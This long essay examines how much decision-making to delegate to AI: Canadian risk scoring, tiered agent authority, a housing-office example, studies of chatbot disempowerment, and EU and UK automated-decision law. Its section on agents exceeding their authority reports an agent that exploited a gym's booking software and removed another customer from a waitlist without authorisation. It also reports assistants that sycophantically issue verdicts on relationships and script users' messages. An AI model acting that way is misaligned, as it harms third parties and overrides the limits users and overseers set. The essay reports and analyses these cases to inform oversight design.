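Mitigation points can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. If a benefits system collects 96 risk points, or 57%, it falls in Level III, and a human must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to about 48%, which is Level II, and the system may decide alone. Rewarding departments for safeguards makes sense if the only worry is error, but documenting data well does not weaken a claimant's interest in having a judge who could relent.

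The questions about impact on people, which cover rights, health, income and reversibility, are worth 52 points, and those about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum for impact, type of decision and the project's general risk profile, but nothing elsewhere, would have 82 points, or 49%, and reach only Level II. That is unlikely in practice, because a system with such serious effects would almost certainly use personal data, which adds points. Still, whether a human must decide depends partly on technical matters that may mean little to the person affected.

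Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, where they get no credit, but on risk questions knowing less about a system can lower the system's level.

### Tiers of authority for AI agents

Canada assigns one level to a whole project. A single level doesn't suit an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions in other software to reach a goal, because some of its actions may be harmless and others serious. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes an Agentic Delegation Policy, which sorts each action into one of three tiers. The paper's main example is an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. It may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may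 never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order, even if told to.

The policy also specifies when the agent must stop. For example, if a chart is missing information and the agent cannot resolve this within two hours, it must hand the case back. Without such a rule, an agent may keep trying. When the hospital upgrades the underlying model, it must retest whether the agent stays within its tiers, and a clinician must approve the result.

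Before writing any of this, the team has to show that it needs an agent. It sets a target in advance, which in the hospital example is to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Arora and colleagues apply the same test to an agent for reviewing computer code and reject the agent because a simpler tool would do.

The three tiers are more precise than Canada's levels, and no amount of mitigation moves an action out of the prohibited tier. The proposal is less helpful for choosing a tier. It follows OpenAI's guidance, which is based on whether an agent can change records, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it has and how much money is involved. Those factors leave out whether people disagree about the values at stake and how easily a decision can be challenged, which matter more in a housing office than in a code repository. The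 evidence for the proposal is also thin so far. Two senior practitioners advised on it, and Arora and colleagues describe testing it on real systems as the next step.

### How independently a system acts and how much it can do

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates two properties that people often combine when they ask how automated something is. The paper calls them autonomy and agency, but this section uses "independence" and "reach", which are clearer because the original terms also describe people. Each property has five levels. Independence runs from a system that carries out single commands to one that works alone while a person watches. Reach runs from a system that can only reason about the text it receives to one that can make payments or change official records.

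A system that updates official records only when a clerk tells it to has great reach but little independence. One that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings for staff has great independence but cannot alter any record. Safin and Balta think both designs can be acceptable in regulated work. They are much more doubtful about systems with a lot of both reach and independence, because the more independently a system acts, the fewer chances people have to correct it.

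They also point out that whether an action can be undone does not depend on who approved it. A payment is just as hard to recover if a manager authorised it. So an agency should not lower a decision's irreversibility score just because someone will sign it off.

The scheme is less useful for finding hidden decisions. A tool that reads and ranks housing applications without changing any record would be only at the middle level of reach, even though its ranking might determine who gets a flat. An agency could use the five questions to decide how much authority to give a system, then use independence and reach to design one that has no more than that.

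### Six decisions in a housing office

Suppose a city housing office wants software to help with six decisions. The scores below are illustrative, and another office could reasonably choose different ones.

| Decision | Effect on rights | Hard to undo | People affected | Disputed values | Hard to challenge | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send reminders about missing documents | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Decide |
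| Set the order of routine repairs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Decide |
| Choose which districts are pre-ticked on the application form | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Propose |
| Pick applications for a fraud check | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Propose |
| Start eviction proceedings | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Reserved |
| Rank the waiting list | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Reserved |

Fraud checks get the top score for how hard they are to challenge because applicants don't know the system has picked them. Eviction affects few people, and a court will hear the case, but many tenants have no lawyer. The waiting list has the highest total because its order depends on disputed values. People disagree about whether a disabled applicant should come before an overcrowded family or someone who has waited nine years.

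The office can reserve the ranking for people without making staff sort 3,000 files by hand if it splits the decision. Elected councillors set the number of points for each kind of need, and caseworkers judge the medical evidence. The software can then add up the points alone, because addition needs no judgement.

The office then records that the housing director can suspend any of the software's permissions on the same day, and that only the council can restore them. It will reassess all six decisions after a year, or sooner if the vendor replaces the model.

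### A decision that changes level

Choosing the pre-ticked districts is the hardest of the six decisions to place. Each month, the software chooses which districts to tick in advance on the form, based on where flats have recently become free. Applicants can untick them, but many won't notice. This decision has a total of 6, so the software may only propose the setting, and a member of staff must approve it.

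If the office gives double weight to effect on rights and difficulty of undoing, the maximum score rises from 15 to 21. The system may then make decisions that score up to 7 and propose those that score from 8 to 14. The choice of which districts to pre-tick scores 7, so the system may now make it alone. The other five decisions keep their levels.

The case for the double weighting is that losing a home is far worse than having to untick a box. Staff have limited time, and approving default settings leaves them less of it for eviction files.

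The case for equal weighting is that small effects add up. Over several years, the pre-ticked boxes could move poorer tenants to the edge of the city without anyone voting for it. Complaints might never reveal this, because no single applicant would have lost much. Approval also takes little time, since one person can check the month's setting for every applicant at once. Equal weighting seems better for this decision, provided that person does more than click "approve". The office should publish whichever weights it prefers before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could choose the ones that give the answer it wants.

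### Agents that exceed their authority

A limit on delegation protects people only if the system keeps to it. In 2026, The Indian Express reported that an Australian man had asked an AI agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, exploited weaknesses in the gym's software. It made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed someone ahead of him on the list. He had not authorised it to use any means necessary to get him a place.

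Booking a gym class would score close to zero on all five questions, so an agent could reasonably do it alone. But the agent also decided to take away another person's place, a decision that nobody had listed or scored. That person had not delegated anything and may not have known whom to complain to.

The case also shows why a list of permissions may understate an agent's reach. The man had no right to remove other customers, so he could not have given the agent that right. The agent gained the ability to remove them through a flaw in the gym's software. An agency that judges an agent's reach by the access it has granted could also underestimate it.

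Some controls depend less than others on the agent's own judgement. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the system always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent asks for help when it judges that it should not continue. Escalation would not have helped at the gym if the agent detected no problem with its actions. A checkpoint before any change to a booking would have given the man a chance to refuse, provided the agent could not bypass it and showed him what it was about to do. The newspaper also cites a Wharton business school guide to agent adoption, which recommends that users be able to edit, pause, stop or reverse an agent's actions. Reversing the booking might have restored the other customer's place, but only if someone noticed before the class.

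An agency should therefore test whether an agent stays within its limits before relying on those limits, including in cases where breaking a rule is the easiest way to reach the goal. Buyers often cannot tell whether the developer has run such tests. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but the housing office cannot rely on results it has not seen. Until it has such results, it should let the agent work only on copies of the tenancy records.

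## Personal decisions made with an AI assistant

A housing office can score its decisions, publish the weights and name someone to switch the software off. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her boyfriend has none of those safeguards. She is free to delegate the decision, but she has reason to want to know whether the assistant is helping her decide or making the decision for her.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, gives the example of a user in a troubled relationship who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. The assistant might confirm the suspicion based on only one side of the story. It might advise the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, or draft a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged. A good friend might do any of these things, and might be right. So the kind of help people get does not show whether that help has replaced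 their own judgement.

### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their values. "Values" here means lasting principles, not passing preferences. A conversation with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it pushes someone further in any of these ways.

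One example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species, which would make her beliefs inaccurate. Or she might know about the species but, under pressure she doesn't notice, accept that economic needs should override protecting them. That judgement would not be authentically hers. In the third case, she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and asks the assistant to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, her action conflicts with her values. The definition doesn't favour conservation, since an assistant could equally mislead her into thinking that scrubland was precious forest.

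This definition adds accurate beliefs to Prunkl's division of autonomy into authenticity and the ability to act. A man could follow his own values and act effectively on them but still end a good relationship because he had a false belief about his partner. The definition also leaves out some common worries. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars if the person now has GPS and can still see the world accurately and act on her values. They also do not count deference in itself, because adults sometimes have good reason to let someone else lead.

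However, the definition leaves out the value of choosing for oneself. If an assistant knew a woman's values perfectly, kept her accurately informed, and chose her job, her city and her husband to match, she would not be situationally disempowered by this definition unless she valued choosing for herself.

The definition still suggests some useful checks for most conversations. The woman asking about her boyfriend could consider which of her beliefs about him come from what she saw and which from the assistant's interpretation. She could try to explain, without rereading the chat, why leaving matters more to her than staying. Before sending a message, she could ask whether she would stand by each sentence if he rang her about it. If she can do all this, the assistant has probably helped her decide rather than decided for her, even if it wrote every word of the message.

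### What the study of Claude conversations found

Sharma and colleagues applied the definition to about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, without anyone reading them. A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three types. The software then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries that did not identify anyone. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating would pass even if a human had chosen "severe".

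The ratings measure potential for disempowerment, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. For value judgements, asking the assistant to say whether one is a good person counts as moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance counts as severe. These are the approximate rates, from Anthropic's summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
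|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential to distort actions is the most common type at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level. This may be because a severe rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in different parts of life, and a single conversation seldom shows that.

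At the measured rate of 0.076%, severe distortion of beliefs would occur in 76,000 of every 100 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat 100 million as a cautious estimate of one day's conversations with a large chatbot. The calculation assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which may not be true.

An assistant that looks safe on average could also be much less safe for the woman asking about her boyfriend, because rates differ widely by topic. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The paper reports about 5% each for health and for society and culture. Software development had a rate below 1% but made up roughly 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall average.

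In one group of cases, people asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent the text almost unchanged and came back for the next instruction. In other cases, Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, and few pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily handing over their judgement and that Claude was going along with it. This calls for different tests from those for a system that sets out to influence its users.

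### Why users liked the flagged conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that, for all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training an assistant to maximise these ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

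Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted judgement or sent a message that was not really theirs. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

This evidence also has a more innocent explanation, since people are usually pleased to get a clear answer to a question, and the answer may have been good. The ratings cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and don't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer. When they used it to choose the highest-scoring replies to 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering replies did not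 change much. So ordinary training may not push assistants towards taking over decisions, but it doesn't reliably prevent them from doing so.

### Potential and actual harm

A high rate of potential for disempowerment can coexist with a low rate of harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her illness. Almost every appointment therefore has potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that control to benefit the patient. Many of the flagged relationship conversations may likewise have ended with someone making a decision she still endorses.

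The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot, and those whose values have shifted may never notice.

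The study cannot show how many people Claude harmed. It examined conversations one at a time, so it could not follow anyone through a month of advice. A Claude model rated the conversations, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers recommend interviews, studies that follow people over several sessions, and randomised trials. Of these, interviewing users some weeks later would be the best remedy.

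Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. As models improved, people may have had fewer technical failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback.

### Testing assistants before people rely on them

Before releasing an assistant, developers can also test how it responds to invented requests. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they think support human agency. The scores in the table are averages across all the models.

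| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
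| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes 3,000 candidate requests from instructions and examples supplied by the researchers, then scores them for quality. The researchers' software keeps the best 2,000, sorts them into 500 groups of similar requests and takes one from each group. After the model being tested has answered all 500, another OpenAI model, o3, grades each answer. It starts from ten points and deducts some for each fault on a fixed list. For example, an answer loses seven points if it gives the complete solution to a student who asked for hints about a statistics problem.

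The test of deferring important decisions comes closest to the woman's question about her boyfriend. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on average, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models also supported agency most overall, but they came last at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1% against Meta's 56.2%. They were the most likely to steer the palindrome lover towards the money. Someone choosing an assistant should therefore look at the behaviour that matters to them rather than the overall ranking.

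Scores can also change sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. For asking clarifying questions, twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while the newest ones scored between 62% and 81%. The newest models in the published results are GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, and all three developers have since released newer models. Because earlier scores changed so much, these results are a poor guide to current assistants. The code is public, so anyone with access to a newer model can rerun the tests.

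An obvious objection is that OpenAI's models wrote the requests and graded the answers, including answers from OpenAI's own models. To check the grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had three other models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, repeat it for 20 of the 25 models tested. The four graders ranked the models in much the same order. The researchers also asked 468 people to assess 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32.

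This is good evidence that o3 applies the list of faults consistently, but weaker evidence that the list measures agency, because the human raters worked from similar materials. If deducting points for a direct recommendation is a mistake, a consistent grader will make it every time. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what agency requires, and advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

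### What people want to delegate and what they do delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each area of life, and chose how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all (4). Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed closely by communication (2.37). Mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51), and people wanted no AI involvement in 32% of those cases. Across all tasks, people chose complete delegation only 15% of the time.

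Trust in the AI was strongly associated with wanting to delegate more. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, though this association was much weaker. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps oversight or the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The figures only partly support this conclusion. About 26% of the answers asked for both assistance and independent action, but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Many respondents may have taken that right for granted. People who wanted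 no AI involvement were not asked this question, and most respondents were already familiar with AI, so the results may not apply to people who rarely use it.

Anthropic (2026) let Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 without seeing the text. More than half involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo, and such work was especially common when people wanted legal or financial guidance. The user set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and users generally adapted what Claude produced. This suggests that most people stay in charge most of the time, even when a lot is at stake. The finding is compatible with the earlier Claude study, which found severe problems in a small minority of conversations.

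There is less evidence about agents that act for people. Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, carries out tasks on websites for its user. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a usage study which found that Comet was used mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. The review also reports that people in richer countries use Perplexity more. These findings give little evidence of which personal decisions users hand over. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet proceeds on its own once a user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. The respondent who wanted to confirm each appointment would probably prefer the second design.

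### Delegation and dishonesty

People can also act against their own values through an assistant that has not influenced them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which people instructed machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do.

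*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) explains that people requested more dishonesty when they could set a broad goal or supply training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. According to a summary in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people tempted to lie for money are more dishonest when they delegate to AI than when they decide for themselves.

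A plausible explanation is that a vague goal lets people avoid admitting what they are asking for. Someone who would never write "I was ill that week" in a false insurance claim might still tell an assistant to get the largest payout it can. A human agent might object, giving her a chance to reconsider. With a compliant machine, she may never face the lie as her own decision. The experiments used artificial tasks with money at stake, so they do not show how often this happens with family messages or job applications. They still give designers a reason to make assistants ask before including a claim the user has not confirmed.

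Delegation can affect other people too. In an experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants often let a language model make social decisions for them when the other person could not tell. Overall payoffs did not fall when participants could delegate secretly. But a boyfriend who receives a heartfelt apology might still reasonably care whether his girlfriend wrote it herself.

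### Asking, offering options and declining to decide

An assistant can leave more of a decision with the user by asking what she values before replying, setting out options with reasons for each, or declining to make the choice. A user who wants an answer may find all three paternalistic.

Clarifying questions from an assistant are most useful when the answer depends on something only the user knows. Whether a woman should leave her boyfriend may depend on whether she wants children and he does not, which the assistant can't learn from general knowledge. But if she asked which of two polite messages sounded warmer, five questions about her values would be irritating. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate best guess.

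Whoever writes a list of options has a lot of influence over the choice, even though options seem more neutral. If the assistant offers "leave now", "set an ultimatum" and "try counselling", it has left out waiting a month and talking to his sister. She could make the final choice after the assistant had already made most of the decision, so Park's distinction between formal and real authority applies here as it does in an office. Inviting her to add her own option would help a little, as would explaining what each option assumes about him.

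Declining to give an opinion is the most protective choice and the hardest to justify. Suppose the woman has thought about leaving for a year, has talked to her friends, and now wants a frank opinion. If the assistant replies that only she can decide, it tells her something she already knows and withholds the opinion she asked for. It also overrides her choice to seek that opinion before deciding. Declining could do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask.

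Those who think an assistant should decline to answer can point to the people who regretted the messages they had sent, and to the high ratings for conversations that reinforced false beliefs. A user's satisfaction at the time is not enough to show that a direct answer served her well. However, this is a better argument against overconfident answers than against answers in general. An assistant can give its view of the relationship while pointing out that it has heard only one side and that a different account of last weekend would change its advice. It should decline to diagnose the boyfriend as a narcissist, however much she wants a verdict, because it has no good basis for one.

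For most personal decisions, the best default seems to be a direct answer with reasons and the main uncertainty, followed by a question only if the user's reply would change the advice. Users could choose a blunter or more exploratory style in advance. The assistant should be more cautious when a choice would be hard to undo or when someone asks for instructions before every step. In an acute crisis, it should put the person's immediate safety first, as Sharma and colleagues also recommend, even if that means being more directive.

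Developers should check that these features do more than change the wording. The model that Sharma and colleagues used to grade replies sometimes rated the same advice higher because it ended with a phrase like "but you know best". Adding such a phrase to every reply would improve the score without helping anyone think. A better test would compare two versions of an assistant by asking users a month later whether they still agree with their decision and whether they can explain it.

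## Decisions about individual rights and basic freedoms

A claimant who is refused a benefit cannot ignore the decision the way a user can ignore a chatbot's advice. She did not choose the agency's software and may not know that the agency has any, so she has to rely on the law for protection. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

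### Article 22 step by step

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. To apply it, an official has to work out whether the decision is solely automated, whether its effects are serious enough, whether an exception applies, and what safeguards that exception requires.

A decision is solely automated if no human has a real part in it. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that token involvement does not count and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the result. A caseworker who signs 300 refusals a day without opening a file therefore does not take the agency's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. One who reads each file and sometimes disagrees with the software probably does, even if she usually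 accepts its answer.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, as when an agency refuses child benefit or a government denies citizenship. Decisions about access to health care, a university place or a job can have similarly significant effects. The threshold of legal or similarly significant effects excludes most small decisions, such as which districts a housing office preselects on its application form, even if their effects accumulate over the years.

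An organisation may still automate a serious decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will nearly always need such a law, because claimants have no contract with the agency and can hardly consent freely when they need the money.

The safeguards in Article 22 depend on which exception permits the automated decision. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, she can at least demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list any. A customer refused a loan may therefore have clearer rights than a claimant refused a benefit, because the claimant's safeguards depend on the national statute.

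A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion and political opinions. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in either case. This rule protects the woman with the back injury because the software reads her medical records.

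Even when Article 22 applies in full, a person usually becomes involved only after the software has decided. An organisation relying on a contract can let software make all its refusals and have a person review only the cases of those who object. Huq's worry about who objects, and whether they are the people with the best cases, applies here.

### Scores that somebody else relies on

Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made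 the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender could not explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had produced it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not decided anything. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

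The reasoning about credit also extends to public agencies. Suppose a welfare office buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its caseworkers stop payments to 97% of the people the contractor marks red. The caseworkers make the formal decision, but they seem to draw strongly on the score, so the contractor may be making an automated decision too. This is a legal version of Park's distinction between formal and real authority. The court did not say how low the share must be for the scoring not to count as an automated decision, but an office whose staff rejected a third of the scores would have a much better defence.

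### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the same court ruled on how much an organisation has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay. She wanted to know why, and the GDPR entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

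According to the court, the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the agency tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. For example, the agency might explain that she would have passed if it had not recorded an unpaid bill from 2019, and she could then check whether she had paid that bill.

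Trade secrets do not justify a flat refusal to explain a decision. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person affected may see.

This kind of explanation works well for finding factual errors, but it is less useful to someone who accepts the facts and thinks the rule is unfair. A claimant might learn that she would have qualified if she lived in another postcode, without learning why postcodes count at all. To challenge the use of postcodes, she would need the agency to justify its criteria.

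### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision setting out when organisations may make them. It also wanted to clarify the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work, so a lender whose staff could review applications may not be able to rely on the exception. Under the Commission's proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could make it.

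Member states have changed their position on Article 22. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that their first compromise had dropped the change to the article. Part of that change later returned. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with the familiar safeguards. But under a recital kept in the June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the fact that a human could make a decision about a contract does not rule out automating it.

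The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament would begin once Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore remains law in December 2026. Summaries of the Council's position, such as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), concentrate on other parts of the package, so a company planning around the new wording should read the adopted text.

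Supporters want legal certainty. Businesses have complained that it is unclear when automation is necessary, since a human could always do the work more slowly. The safeguards would remain, so a customer could still ask for a person. Addleshaw Goddard lists the change among the proposals that the EU's data protection authorities welcomed in a joint opinion, though the authorities suggested amending some of them.

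Opponents think the Commission's version would reverse the starting point. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to moving away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026) makes a similar complaint. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, makes the most precise criticism in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can make automation necessary by designing a service that relies on it. An online lender, for example, could pass the test by employing no loan officers.

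The June draft only partly addresses her point. It would require a company to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to compare those methods with the human alternative.

The change would matter most to customers. It would have little effect on the woman claiming disability benefit, because her benefits agency relies on a law rather than a contract. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, points out that other EU laws, including the one protecting people who work through online platforms, build on the GDPR. Weakening the GDPR would not repeal those protections, but it could indirectly make them harder to enforce by leaving workers with less information.

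### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The UK has already gone further. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to make most significant decisions by software alone. They can rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

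In exchange, the safeguards apply more widely. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts regulators' earlier advice into law. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

In the government's view, this lets firms and public bodies automate routine decisions without first establishing which narrow exception applies. People who are wrongly refused can still have a human review the decision.

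Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that the reform shifts the burden onto the person affected, who must realise that something has gone wrong, find the right procedure and make a request. Under a ban, the organisation has to justify itself before it starts. The power given to ministers is also a weakness, because a future government could decide that fairly little human involvement counts as meaningful.

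The reform affects some benefit claimants more than others. A disability claim depends on health data, so the stricter rule still covers it. A claim for help with rent might depend only on income and household size, so an agency could now automate it much more freely.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect someone whose case a human decided on the advice of software, unless the software's score itself counts as a decision. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by their level of risk, partly fills this gap. Under its Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or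 fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act probably began on 2 August 2026, the date originally set. In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reported that most other provisions kept the original date. The right to an explanation is in a part of the Act on remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so the more natural reading is that the postponement does not cover it.

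An agency could argue against this because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those lawmakers postponed. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A court may have to settle the question. It is safer for an agency to provide explanations now, especially since it may already owe them under the GDPR or national administrative law.

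### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, humans took part in the decisions and serious harm still followed. The tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

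Civil servants then examined the applications with the highest scores. This was the first point where a person could have intervened, but Amnesty International found that the officials knew only that a file was suspicious, not why the model had given it a high score.

Officials, not the software, demanded the money back, and they applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. They refused normal repayment plans to parents they classed as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency. Human suspicion therefore harmed many of the victims, whether or not the model was involved.

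People had several later chances to stop this. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents, and a lawyer inside the authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019.

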